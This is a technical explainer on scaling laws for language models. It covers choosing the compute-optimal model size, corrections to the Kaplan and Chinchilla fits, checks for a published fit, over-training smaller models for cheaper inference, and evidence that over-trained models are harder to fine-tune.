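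Small budgets are worth including because they widen the range with little extra compute. Porian and colleagues used 12 budgets that doubled from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.56 × 10^19 FLOPs. A machine sustaining 10^15 operations per second would finish a run at the largest budget in about seven hours. Even at this scale, the tuned experiments gave an exponent close to 0.5. The study needed over 900 runs in total, but that includes repeating the whole experiment under several set-ups.

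### What a wrong size costs

For a fixed compute budget, loss changes little near the best model size. One way to measure the effect of a wrong size is to calculate how much less compute a model of the best size would have needed to reach the same loss. With the corrected formula, a size that is wrong by a given factor wastes the same percentage of compute at every budget, because the size and text terms shrink in proportion to each other along the line of best sizes.

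| Error in model size | Compute wasted if too large | Compute wasted if too small |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 2% | 2% |
| 1.5 times | 6% | 6% |
| 2 times | 16% | 16% |
| 4 times | 49% | 48% |

Czech and colleagues made a similar calculation from Meta's published isoFLOP data for Llama 3, whose largest model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs to train. Their parabola fit gave about 60 per cent more tokens than their formula fit, and so a model about 1.6 times too small. They estimate that using it would waste 6.5 per cent of the compute, worth about $1.4 million. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives 7.5 per cent for the same error. The loss curve is similarly flat for small models. In *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, a fixed 20 tokens per parameter kept the loss within 1 per cent of the best fitted value at every budget from 3 × 10^15 to 10^19 FLOPs.

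These percentages help a developer decide whether small runs are worth making. In the invented example, the small runs use 7 per cent as much compute as the planned run. Choosing the wrong size wastes that much only if the size is off by a factor of about 1.6 or more. Changing the size by some factor changes the ratio of tokens to parameters by the square of that factor. The developer could therefore skip the small runs, use 20 tokens per parameter, and waste less compute than the small runs would use, unless the true best ratio is below about 8 or above about 50. Nanochat's ratio of 10.5 is inside that range. But the small runs also yield good learning rates and batch sizes, and they use a smaller share of the compute when the planned run is larger.

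The same relative error in model size raises the loss by many more nats at small budgets than at large ones. By the corrected formula, a model twice the best size has a loss 0.037 nats higher at 6 × 10^18 FLOPs, but only 0.005 higher at Chinchilla's budget. In real isoFLOP experiments, individual runs typically scatter around the fitted curve by 0.01 to 0.05 nats. At small budgets, a handful of runs can locate the minimum despite this scatter. In the invented example, raising the 800-million-parameter model's loss by 0.02 nats moves the estimated best size only from 238 million to 227 million. At Chinchilla's scale, the same scatter would hide a twofold error in model size, so even a developer who could afford several runs at that scale would struggle to find the best size directly.

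### A fit from 22 small runs

A complete scaling-law fit can require very little computing. In *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation*, Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog (2026) estimated a scaling law for a transformer that models gene activity in single cells, running all their experiments on a single Nvidia H100 processor. They converted each cell's measurements into eight tokens and trained the model to predict the next token, as a language model does.

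They trained five model sizes, from 1.3 million to 83.9 million parameters, on 38 million to 362 million cells, in 22 combinations. Width and depth grew in fixed proportion, so that a larger model was not also a differently shaped one. They fitted the loss formula directly and found

L = 2.90 + 20,500/N^0.81 + 4,280/D^0.57

where D counts cells. Counting tokens instead would change the constant 4,280 but not the exponents. The best size therefore grows as C^0.41 and the best number of cells as C^0.59. Ten times the compute calls for about 2.6 times the parameters and 3.9 times the cells, whereas the text rule calls for a little over three times each.

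Sharipov and colleagues kept four further runs out of the fit, and the formula predicted all four losses to within 0.5 per cent. Most of the loss is the floor of 2.90, so a small percentage error can still be large relative to the distance above the floor. For the run on the most cells, the predicted loss was 2.960 and the measured loss 2.948. The error of 0.012 is a fifth of the predicted distance above the floor. The fit is good enough to show that data should grow faster than parameters in this range, but extrapolating it to models hundreds of times larger would be risky.

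The design also helps explain why other groups had reported that single-cell models stop improving with more data. Most of those studies added data at a fixed or uncontrolled model size. In the fitted formula, the loss then levels off once the text term (here, the cell term) is small compared with the size term, even though a larger model would still gain from the extra data. A developer who varies only the amount of data or only the model size can mistake this plateau for the limit of what training can achieve.

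## How the estimate goes wrong and how to check it

Small runs make it possible to estimate the best model size with little compute, but they are also the source of most of the known errors in these estimates. Flaws that distort small runs more than large ones change the fitted exponent. If the exponent for model size is fitted as 0.73 instead of 0.50, extrapolating over a thousandfold increase in compute makes the planned model about five times larger.

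### Why the 2020 and 2022 rules disagree

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the gap came from the 2020 study's learning-rate schedule, which suited much longer runs than most of those analysed in the study. Porian and colleagues tested this by reproducing the 2020 result and then removing its flaws one at a time. They trained models of 5 million to 901 million parameters on two web corpora, OpenWebText2 (about 30 billion tokens) and RefinedWeb (about 600 billion). With the 2020 settings, the exponent for model size was 0.86 on OpenWebText2 and 0.84 on RefinedWeb. Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 in 2020, then lowered it to 0.73 to correct for their very large batches.

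| Set-up on RefinedWeb | Exponent for model size | Range of best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 settings | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Output layer counted, shorter warm-up | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| The same, with a matched schedule for every run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Output layer counted, shorter warm-up, settings tuned for each size, constant learning rate | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

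The schedule explains little of the gap. The largest correction came from the output layer, the matrix that turns the network's final list of numbers into a score for every vocabulary entry. Kaplan and colleagues left the vocabulary table out of N, but their networks also used it as the output layer. Looking up a token in the table takes no FLOPs, while scoring every possible next token means multiplying by the whole table. Leaving the table out understated the compute by about 10 per cent for the larger models and about 90 per cent for the smallest.

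Counting only the parameters in a model's layers exaggerates how fast the best size grows, which raises the exponent. For example, with a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, a model with 4 layers of width 256 has 3.1 million parameters in its layers and 12.9 million in its output matrix. A model with 16 layers of width 1,024 has 201 million in its layers and 51 million in its output matrix. The parameters in the layers grow 64-fold from the first model to the second, but the total grows only 16-fold.

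Porian and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Pearce and Song (2024), who reanalysed the recovered Chinchilla data and traced much of the gap to the same cause. Schaeffer and colleagues report that counting the vocabulary table raised Pearce and Song's fitted α, the exponent on model size in the loss formula, from 0.135 to 0.366. With the corrected β of 0.366, the two α values give growth exponents of 0.73 and 0.50, which are the 2020 and 2022 results.

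The effect appears even in simple models. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained two-layer transformers on passages of 100 tokens. The best model size grew as C^0.74 when N excluded the vocabulary table, but model size and the amount of text grew at nearly the same rate when N included it. The learning-rate schedule was the same in both cases.

The long warm-up raised the exponent in a different way. At small budgets, the best runs used extra tokens to get past the warm-up. As the budget grew, the best number of tokens rose slowly from that inflated starting point, so most of the extra compute went into model size. At the smallest budgets, Porian and colleagues lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats by shortening the warm-up, and by up to another 0.5 by tuning the settings. Neither change made much difference at larger budgets.

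After these corrections, the predicted best size at Chinchilla's budget was within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's actual size. All three flaws have less effect as models grow, because the output layer becomes a negligible share of the compute, a fixed warm-up becomes a small part of the run, and the settings matter less. They pose the greatest risk to a developer who has data only from small runs.

### Published constants that do not fit the data

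The 2022 paper's loss formula implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but its other two methods gave ratios near 20, and Chinchilla was trained at about that ratio. Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found two reasons for the discrepancy.

One error came from rounding. The paper gives β, the exponent on the amount of text, as 0.28, but a comment in its source file gives 0.2849. For a run on 100 billion tokens, the rounded value raises the text term from 0.30 to 0.34 nats, an error larger than the typical scatter between runs.

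The other was the program that fitted the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues had it minimise the average error over the data points instead of the sum. The average was so small that the program met its stopping rule before the constants had settled, as the team later confirmed.

Anyone can check the published constants by putting them into the solution for the best size:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

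For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs, C/6 is 9.6 × 10^22. With the rounded constants, G is (0.34 × 406.4 ÷ (0.28 × 410.7))^(1/0.62), or 1.34. Raising 9.6 × 10^22 to the power 0.28/0.62 gives 2.39 × 10^10. Multiplying this by G gives a best size of 32 billion parameters, and dividing 9.6 × 10^22 by that size gives 3.0 trillion tokens. The table repeats the calculation for the more precise constants in the source file and for the refit.

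| Constants | A | α | B | β | Best size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Published, unrounded | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refit | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2,085.4 | 0.3658 | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

Rounding the constants is enough to make the recommended model a fifth smaller. If the refit is right, a developer who used the rounded constants at this budget would waste about a fifth of the compute.

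The published uncertainty was also suspiciously small. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate an 80 per cent interval about 0.05 wide, and calculate that an interval as narrow as the published one would require about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated their uncertainty by refitting the formula to random resamples of the data. Each refit also stopped close to its starting point, so they all gave almost the same answer.

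The corrected constants are uncertain too. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, whose losses were unusually high. Including them raised B from 2,085 to 12,530, with a standard error of more than 60,000. For budgets of 10^26 FLOPs and above, their main fit is compatible with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### Which parameters to count

A miscount that affects all models in the same proportion does little harm, so the ambiguous parameter counts in the 2022 paper left the best ratio near 20. Schaeffer and colleagues found the ambiguity by calculating the counts for 50 models from the layer widths and other dimensions listed in the paper. The published counts were all higher than the standard calculation gives, by 3.6 to 15.2 per cent. An attention layer normally has four large matrices, but assuming five reproduced 44 of the 50 published counts.

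They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by a constant moved the best ratio but left its trend unchanged. In the corrected formula, counting every model as 15 per cent larger than it is would lower the best ratio from 20 to about 17.5. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters skewed the fit more, because a fixed number is a large share of a small model. With shifts of up to 40 million parameters, about the size of the smallest model in the data, the fitted α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. At the corrected β, the growth exponent for model size would then range from 0.65 down to 0.43. The vocabulary table has much the same effect, although it grows somewhat with the width of the model.

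Most transformers use nearly all their stored parameters to process each token. Looped models pass each token through the same block of layers several times, so each parameter in the block adds FLOPs on every pass. For these models, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) therefore uses stored parameters to calculate the token-to-parameter ratio and compute-active parameters to calculate FLOPs. All of its looped designs did best with slightly more tokens per stored parameter than the ordinary transformer.

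In mixture-of-experts models, the active parameter count is smaller than the stored count. Suppose a model stores 100 billion parameters and sends each token through 10 billion of them. Training it on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOPs. Using the stored count would overstate the compute tenfold. The run has 10 tokens per stored parameter and 100 per active parameter. Neither is comparable with the 2022 ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which comes from models where the two counts are the same.

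The developer of a mixture-of-experts model needs a separate isoFLOP experiment, with compute calculated from the active parameter count. If the same share of parameters is active at every size, the stored and active counts differ by a constant factor, so the same run is best by either count. The best number of tokens per parameter may still change with scale. Czech and colleagues cite a published fit for one such model, Sparse-NMM, which was trained on several media, in which β is 1.9 times α. The best size then grows with compute C as about C^0.66, so tokens per parameter fall.

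### Too little variety in the runs

A fit can match all of its runs closely and still give an unreliable estimate of the best size if the developer trained every model at the same ratio, say 20 tokens per parameter. Then D = 20N, and the text term B/D^β becomes (B/20^β)/N^β. If α and β are nearly equal, this term has nearly the same shape as the size term, and the runs determine only the sum of the two.

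For example, suppose both exponents are 0.35, so 20^0.35 is 2.85. The constants A = 500 and B = 2,000 give a combined coefficient of 500 + 701, or 1,201. The constants A = 900 and B = 860 give 900 + 301, which is also 1,201. Both sets predict almost the same loss for every model trained at 20 tokens per parameter. But with equal exponents the best ratio is (B/A)^(1/0.35), which is 52 tokens per parameter for the first set and 0.9 for the second.

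Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, derived a test of whether a planned set of ratios is varied enough to separate the two terms. Of 24 published designs they could reconstruct, 13 failed, including three that used a single ratio. Most failed narrowly, so the split between size and text is poorly determined, but the fit is not useless. The 2022 design passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341.

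They also compared two designs in a study of about 1,900 models with 5 million to 77 million parameters. One design used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the other was a grid of 10 model sizes and 12 amounts of text. Formulas fitted to the grid predicted runs left out of the fitting better than formulas fitted to the fixed ratios in 97.3 per cent of comparisons. On Wikipedia text, the best model size grew as C^0.36 in the fixed-ratio fit and as C^0.68 in the grid fit. The grid fit also set the loss floor, E, to zero, which is impossible for real text, so neither exponent is trustworthy. In training runs published by other groups, some with much larger models, grids did no better than fixed-ratio designs with the same number of runs. The mathematical problem with a single ratio holds at any scale, but the practical benefit of a full grid is so far clear only for small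 models.

The remedy takes little extra compute. Kricheli and colleagues suggest splitting the runs evenly between two widely separated ratios of tokens to parameters, such as 20 and 400, and covering a range of model sizes at each. An isoFLOP experiment varies the ratio automatically. In the invented example with 50 million to 800 million parameters, the ratio falls from 400 to 1.6 as the models get larger.

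### Whether the loss formula has the right shape

Even with good data and a careful fit, the loss formula may be too simple. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted it to 80 per cent of the runs in the recovered Chinchilla data and predicted the rest, over 20 random splits. A small neural network and another general-purpose regression method each had almost half the formula's squared error on the unseen runs. Fitting a separate curve for each model size reduced the error on the data to about a sixth of the formula's, but required many more constants. In those curves, the exponent on text varied from about 0.3 to 0.6 with model size, but the formula uses one value for all sizes.

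One recommendation is to replace the formula with neural-network regression. This makes little difference when choosing a model size within the measured range. The neural network gave growth exponents of 0.48 for model size and 0.50 for training text, while the formula gave 0.51 and 0.49.

Outside that range, the choice can matter a lot. Videau and colleagues extrapolated several fits to 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, ten times beyond their data. The Chinchilla formula gave an optimum of about 380 tokens per parameter, while their modified formula and estimates taken directly from the measured losses gave 20 to 40. For the same compute budget, the Chinchilla formula would lead to a model three to four times smaller than the other methods would.

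The floor, E, is also easy to get wrong. Some studies leave it out, since a power law without a floor is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. In the corrected formula with unlimited text, the loss falls from 2.61 at 100 million parameters to 1.98 at 10 billion. A straight line through those two points on such a chart corresponds to an exponent of 0.06, but the part of the loss above the floor falls with an exponent of 0.35. Extended to 10 trillion parameters, the line gives a loss of 1.30, far below the floor of 1.82, while the formula gives 1.83.

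Barkeshli and colleagues found the same distortion in six models from Pythia, a public series all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent and made the squared error almost ten times larger.

The formula also ignores every training setting except N and D. Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, fine-tuned a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to predict final loss from a full description of a run, including its optimiser, learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They trained it on 3,225 logs of models below 430 million parameters from two open projects, and tested it on runs of larger models that used up to ten times more compute. The fine-tuned model's average error was over 40 per cent lower than the Chinchilla formula's on one project's runs and over 20 per cent lower on the other's.

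Part of this gain comes from how the comparison was set up, because many of the runs had deliberately poor settings and the formula gives the same prediction for every run with a given N and D. The neural predictor also depends on the formula, because it learns only the difference between the formula's prediction and the measured loss. Its most obvious use is choosing settings, where it did about as well as a rule designed for learning rate and batch size. Zhang and colleagues do not expect it to work for a new architecture or corpus without further training.

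### Why the best ratio is not always 20

The ratio of 20 is a measurement of one kind of model on one mixture of text. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that both exponents in the loss formula are close to 1/3 for language models in general, which leaves the coefficients to determine the best ratio:

D/N = (c_D/c_N)^3

Here c_D is the coefficient of the text term and c_N is the coefficient of the size term. Because of the cube, small changes in either coefficient have large effects on the best ratio of tokens to parameters. If better text lowers c_D by 10 per cent, the best ratio drops from 20 to about 15. If a better architecture lowers c_N by 10 per cent, the best ratio rises to about 27. The rise agrees with the results for the looped models, which get more out of each stored parameter and do best with slightly more tokens per parameter.

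It could also explain why DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, found a lower best ratio on higher-quality text. Its exponent for model size was close to the Chinchilla value on its main corpus but 0.578 on OpenWebText2, which implies that the best ratio there falls by about two thirds over a thousandfold increase in compute. Porian and colleagues found only 0.52 on OpenWebText2. They suggest that DeepSeek's larger runs probably repeated the corpus, which has only about 30 billion tokens, and repeated text helps less than fresh text. They did not test this, and both effects may have contributed.

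The developers of MiniCPM, a family of small models, fitted a rule that favoured more tokens per parameter than the 2022 rule, and they credited the difference to improvements in model design since then. But Porian and colleagues used most of those improvements and still got a result very close to the 2022 rule. The MiniCPM runs covered only six ratios, from 10 to 60 tokens per parameter, and failed the test by Kricheli and colleagues, so the estimate of the best split between model size and text may be poorly determined.

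Meta's Llama 3 405B has a higher ratio. By the 6ND rule, its training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter. In Meta's isoFLOP experiments, the optimal number of training tokens grew as compute to the power 0.537, so the optimal number of tokens per parameter rises about 1.7-fold for every thousandfold increase in compute.

The higher ratio may partly result from how Meta chose its small runs. When Czech and colleagues refit Meta's data, the parabolas gave 60 per cent more tokens than the loss formula, which makes the ratio of tokens to parameters about 2.6 times higher. If the parabolas give 39 tokens per parameter, the formula gives about 15. The two methods agreed closely after the budgets whose model sizes were badly off-centre, or whose curves were too flat, were dropped. The Llama 3 ratio is therefore weak evidence that newer models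 need twice as much text for their size.

### Checks for a published fit

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many leave out details needed to reproduce their results. Most of the following checks need only the fitted constants and a list of the training runs.

- Put the constants into the formula for the best size at one budget, using as many decimal places as the source gives. Compare the answer with the paper's other methods and with any large model the developer trained. A twofold disagreement in size is worth about a sixth of the compute.
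- Find out what N includes. For models below a few hundred million parameters, recalculate it with the output layer, because that matrix can be larger than everything else in the model.
- Divide training tokens by parameters for every run. If the results are all similar, the fit can predict the loss at that ratio but can't show which ratio is best.
- Check that the formula has a floor, E, and that its fitted value is above zero and below the lowest loss in the data.
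- Compare the stated uncertainty with the number of runs. The Chinchilla refit used 240 runs, and its 80 per cent interval for the exponent was 0.05 wide. A much narrower interval from a similar number of runs suggests a fault in the fitting program.
- Look at the smallest models. If they received only a few hundred updates, or spent most of their training in warm-up, refit without them and see whether the exponent changes.
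- Convert the ratio to bytes per parameter before applying it with a different tokeniser, as Limisiewicz and colleagues advise.
- Train one model well beyond the fitted range and compare its loss with the prediction. Porian and colleagues did this with a 901-million-parameter model at about three times their largest fitted budget, and its loss of 2.943 was on the predicted curve.

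## Choosing a smaller model because it will be used heavily

A developer who knows the compute-optimal size may still have good reason to train a smaller model. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,875 per parameter, although Meta (2024) put the compute-optimal amount at about 200 billion tokens. Training a small model on far more text than is compute-optimal is called over-training. It differs from overfitting because the extra text is fresh and the loss on text outside the training set keeps falling.

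A smaller model needs less compute for inference, which means running the finished model to answer queries. Each token the model reads or writes takes one forward pass, or about 2N FLOPs for a model with N parameters. A larger model could have matched Llama 3 8B with less training compute, as Meta acknowledges, but it would have needed more compute for every query.

### Adding the cost of use

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the usual problem around. They fixed the loss and looked for the parameters N and training tokens D that minimise the total compute for training and use:

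6ND + 2N × D_inf

Here D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process in use over its lifetime. With the three-term loss formula, the cheapest model satisfies

αA/N^α = (βB/D^β) × (1 + D_inf/(3D))

If nobody uses the model, D_inf is zero and the condition reduces to the earlier one for the best split. If the model will process three times as many tokens in use as in training, the last bracket equals 2, so 1 per cent more parameters must lower the loss twice as much as 1 per cent more training tokens. The requirement is stricter because extra parameters also increase the computation needed for every query. The condition has no general algebraic solution, so Sardana and colleagues solve it numerically.

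For example, suppose a developer wants a loss of 2.03 nats and expects the model to process 5 trillion tokens in use. The model that takes the least compute to train to this loss has 30 billion parameters, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula. The table shows what it would take to reach the same loss with smaller models.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training (10^23 FLOPs) | Use (10^23 FLOPs) | Total (10^23 FLOPs) |
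|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 0.58 trillion | 19 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 20 billion | 0.93 trillion | 46 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 14 billion | 1.6 trillion | 118 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 10 billion | 3.6 trillion | 360 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 7 billion | 14.5 trillion | 2,100 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

The 14-billion-parameter model uses 31 per cent less compute in total than the 30-billion one. Below that size, the text needed grows so fast that the extra training compute outweighs the compute saved in use. The formula also implies that a model with fewer than about 4.4 billion parameters could never reach this loss, because its size term alone would be too large.

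Sardana and colleagues calculated a similar case, also starting from 30 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens of use. Their best size was 16.4 billion parameters, trained on 3.27 trillion tokens, for a saving of 16 per cent. Training made up a larger share of their total because they used constants close to those published in 2022, which call for 1.56 trillion tokens to train the 30-billion-parameter model.

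### The case of a billion requests

Counting FLOPs underestimates the cost of using a model, because the model writes its answer one token at a time, which leaves most of the processor idle. Sardana and colleagues assume that processors run at 1 per cent of their peak speed when writing answers and 50 per cent during training. They also account for the cheaper hardware and lower-precision arithmetic that can be used when writing answers. Their calculation uses an average request of 70 input tokens and 215 output tokens.

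At 1.5 billion requests, serving the 30-billion-parameter model takes about a tenth as many FLOPs as training it but costs more money. The cheapest model of equal quality has 16 billion parameters, is trained on 3.35 trillion tokens, and cuts the total cost by 17 per cent. At 17.5 billion requests, or 5 trillion tokens served, the cheapest has 8.6 billion parameters, is trained on 12.1 trillion tokens, and cuts the total cost by 58 per cent.

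The developer has to forecast demand before training, and errors in the forecast change which size appears best. The calculation also assumes that two models with the same loss attract the same number of requests. Sardana and colleagues note that smaller models may attract more because they respond faster.

### Whether quality keeps improving

These recommendations extrapolate the loss formula to hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, far above the ratios in most of the runs used to fit it. Sardana and colleagues tested the extrapolation by training 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on fresh text at 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, though only the smallest size went above 1,000. The loss kept falling across this range, but each further reduction took many more tokens. Average accuracy on a broad set of tests rose as the loss fell.

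The gains at high ratios were smaller than the formula predicts from ordinary runs. When Sardana and colleagues fitted it only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, they got a floor, E, of 0.17 nats, compared with 1.45 for all the runs. A floor that is too low makes the formula overestimate how much a small model gains from extra text. Even the fit to all runs described the 150-million-parameter model poorly. The 7-billion row in the example above is therefore probably too optimistic.

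Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, got better predictions over a narrower range. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three web corpora, at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They rewrote the loss formula in terms of compute C and the ratio M of tokens to parameters, assuming that α and β are equal:

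L = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η)) / C^η

Here η is half of α, and a and b are constants. Over-training changes the bracket but not the exponent on C, so multiplying compute by a given factor reduces the loss above the floor by the same percentage at any ratio of tokens to parameters. Suppose η is 0.18 and the best ratio is 20. A model trained at 640 tokens per parameter then needs about 2.8 times as much compute as a compute-optimal model with the same loss, but it is 3.4 times smaller.

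Gadre and colleagues fitted the formula to five small runs, which took about 100 hours in total on one Nvidia A100 processor. The fit accurately predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times as much compute as the five runs combined. One of the five, an 11-million-parameter model trained on 320 tokens per parameter, used only about 1 per cent of the compute for the fit. Developers who plan to over-train can therefore include such a run while adding little to the total.

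Loss also predicted average performance on other tasks. Using runs that took 20 times less compute, Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tests to within one percentage point. Errors on individual tests were harder to predict. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was compute-optimal, so the result is weaker evidence about heavily over-trained models.

### Llama 3 8B and smaller models

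Meta found that the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models kept improving as their training text grew to 15 trillion tokens, with roughly equal gains from each doubling. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that these models perform better than compute-optimal models that take the same compute to run. Only the 405-billion-parameter model was meant to be close to compute-optimal.

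The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much extra training compute Meta used to get a smaller model. It predicts that a model with 34 billion parameters, trained on 640 billion tokens, would match the loss of Llama 3 8B with 5.5 times less training compute. Llama 3 8B uses fewer FLOPs per token, which would offset its extra training FLOPs after about 11 trillion tokens of use. Since the formula exaggerates the benefit of long training, the matching model is probably smaller than 34 billion parameters and the break-even point later.

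Developers have since trained smaller models at much higher ratios of tokens to parameters. The model card *gemma 3 270m it* (2025) lists 6 trillion training tokens for Google's 270-million-parameter model, three times as many as for the 1-billion-parameter model in the same family. The other figures below come from Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 3B Base* and Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M*.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
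|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 2025 | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | 3,700 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 2025 | 270 million | 6 trillion | 22,000 |
| LFM2.5-350M | 2026 | 350 million | 28 trillion | 80,000 |

Developers chose these figures, but that doesn't mean the last trillions of tokens were worth the compute. For example, Liquid AI increased the training text for its 350-million-parameter model from 10 trillion to 28 trillion tokens and added large-scale reinforcement learning (training on scored answers) in the same release, so the effect of the extra text can't be isolated.

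### Sampling several answers per question

Heavy use can also mean asking the model the same question many times. If each answer has a probability p of being right, the probability that at least one of k independent answers is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 5 per cent of the time has a 75 per cent chance of at least one right answer in 27 attempts. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, used this to choose N, D and k together, under one limit on training and another on inference:

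6ND ≤ training budget

2Nk ≤ inference budget per token

Halving the model's size doubles the number of answers it can give within the inference budget. The best size depends on whether the extra attempts make up for the lower quality of each one.

Roberts and colleagues predicted the result in two ways. The first adds a fourth term, G/k^γ, to the loss formula, so the loss falls as the number of answers, k, grows. The second predicts accuracy directly and allows for some questions being harder than others. For example, suppose a model is right 20 per cent of the time on half the questions and never on the rest. Using its average of 10 per cent, the formula above would give 65 per cent after ten attempts, but the true figure is 45 per cent. Both methods led to much smaller models and many more tokens per parameter than the 2022 rule.

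The tests of these predictions used 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, 85 from Porian and colleagues' study and 21 newly over-trained. In the main comparison, every model used the same training compute, 2.56 × 10^19 FLOPs, and the inference budget allowed 27 answers per question from a 37-million-parameter model but only one from a 901-million-parameter model. Each score is the percentage of questions with at least one right answer.

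| Test | Best over-trained model | Chinchilla-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple reasoning, synthetic questions | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| OpenBookQA, science questions | 1.4% (37 million) | 0.3% (901 million) |
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

The over-trained models did better on all eight tests, but some scores were so low that the result is little evidence about useful models. The comparison is also biased toward over-training on five of the tests, because the Chinchilla-optimal model there had 901 million parameters and, by the 6ND rule, only about 5 training tokens per parameter. On LAMBADA, the 455-million-parameter model had about 21 tokens per parameter and still did clearly worse than the over-trained model.

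Counting a question as solved when any sampled answer is right also assumes that someone can pick out the right one. This is realistic for code with automatic tests but less so for essays or medical advice, where the advantage of sampling a small model many times could be much smaller.

### Harder to fine-tune

Developers train most models further before release, for example by fine-tuning them on a smaller set of examples so that they follow instructions. *EvoLM* (2025) notes that Gadre and colleagues mainly studied models before this stage, leaving open whether their results apply to models after it.

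Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case where extra pre-training made a model worse after fine-tuning. They used OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, whose developers released copies saved at many points in training. They fine-tuned these copies on the same instruction data, choosing the best learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, the copies improved steadily with more text. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2 per cent lower on ARC and performed at the level of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

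The effect appeared beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter. Springer and colleagues did not see it in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but those had at most about 430 tokens per parameter.

They attribute the harm to the model's growing sensitivity to changes in its weights. To test this, they trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models with longer pre-training. At first, the improvement from extra text outweighed this damage, but eventually the damage became larger. Fine-tuning produced the same pattern on several tasks, even with a tuned learning rate.

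They also derived the effect for a two-layer linear network, which learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the error by σ², but it also makes the network more sensitive to the noise, which adds at least 2dγ²σ, where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. Learning a pattern weaker than 2dγ² therefore raises the error once the noise is added. If 2dγ² is 2, learning a pattern of strength 5 removes 25 units of error and adds at least 10, but learning one of strength 1 removes 1 and adds at least 2.

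### Is the extra text to blame?

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) argues that the main cause of this problem is the falling learning rate in pre-training, rather than the number of tokens alone. Copies of a model saved later in training have usually seen both more tokens and lower learning rates, which makes the two effects hard to separate. They can be partly separated in SmolLM3, because its developers held the rate constant for most of the run and lowered it only near the end. The model's sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose sharply. The loss of general ability after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

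Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, and that most of their models had only 1 billion to 3 billion parameters. Springer and colleagues' small models are also evidence that the final learning rate isn't the whole explanation, because sensitivity grew with the amount of text even though every run lowered the rate to zero. Both explanations could still be partly right, since longer runs spend more updates at low rates.

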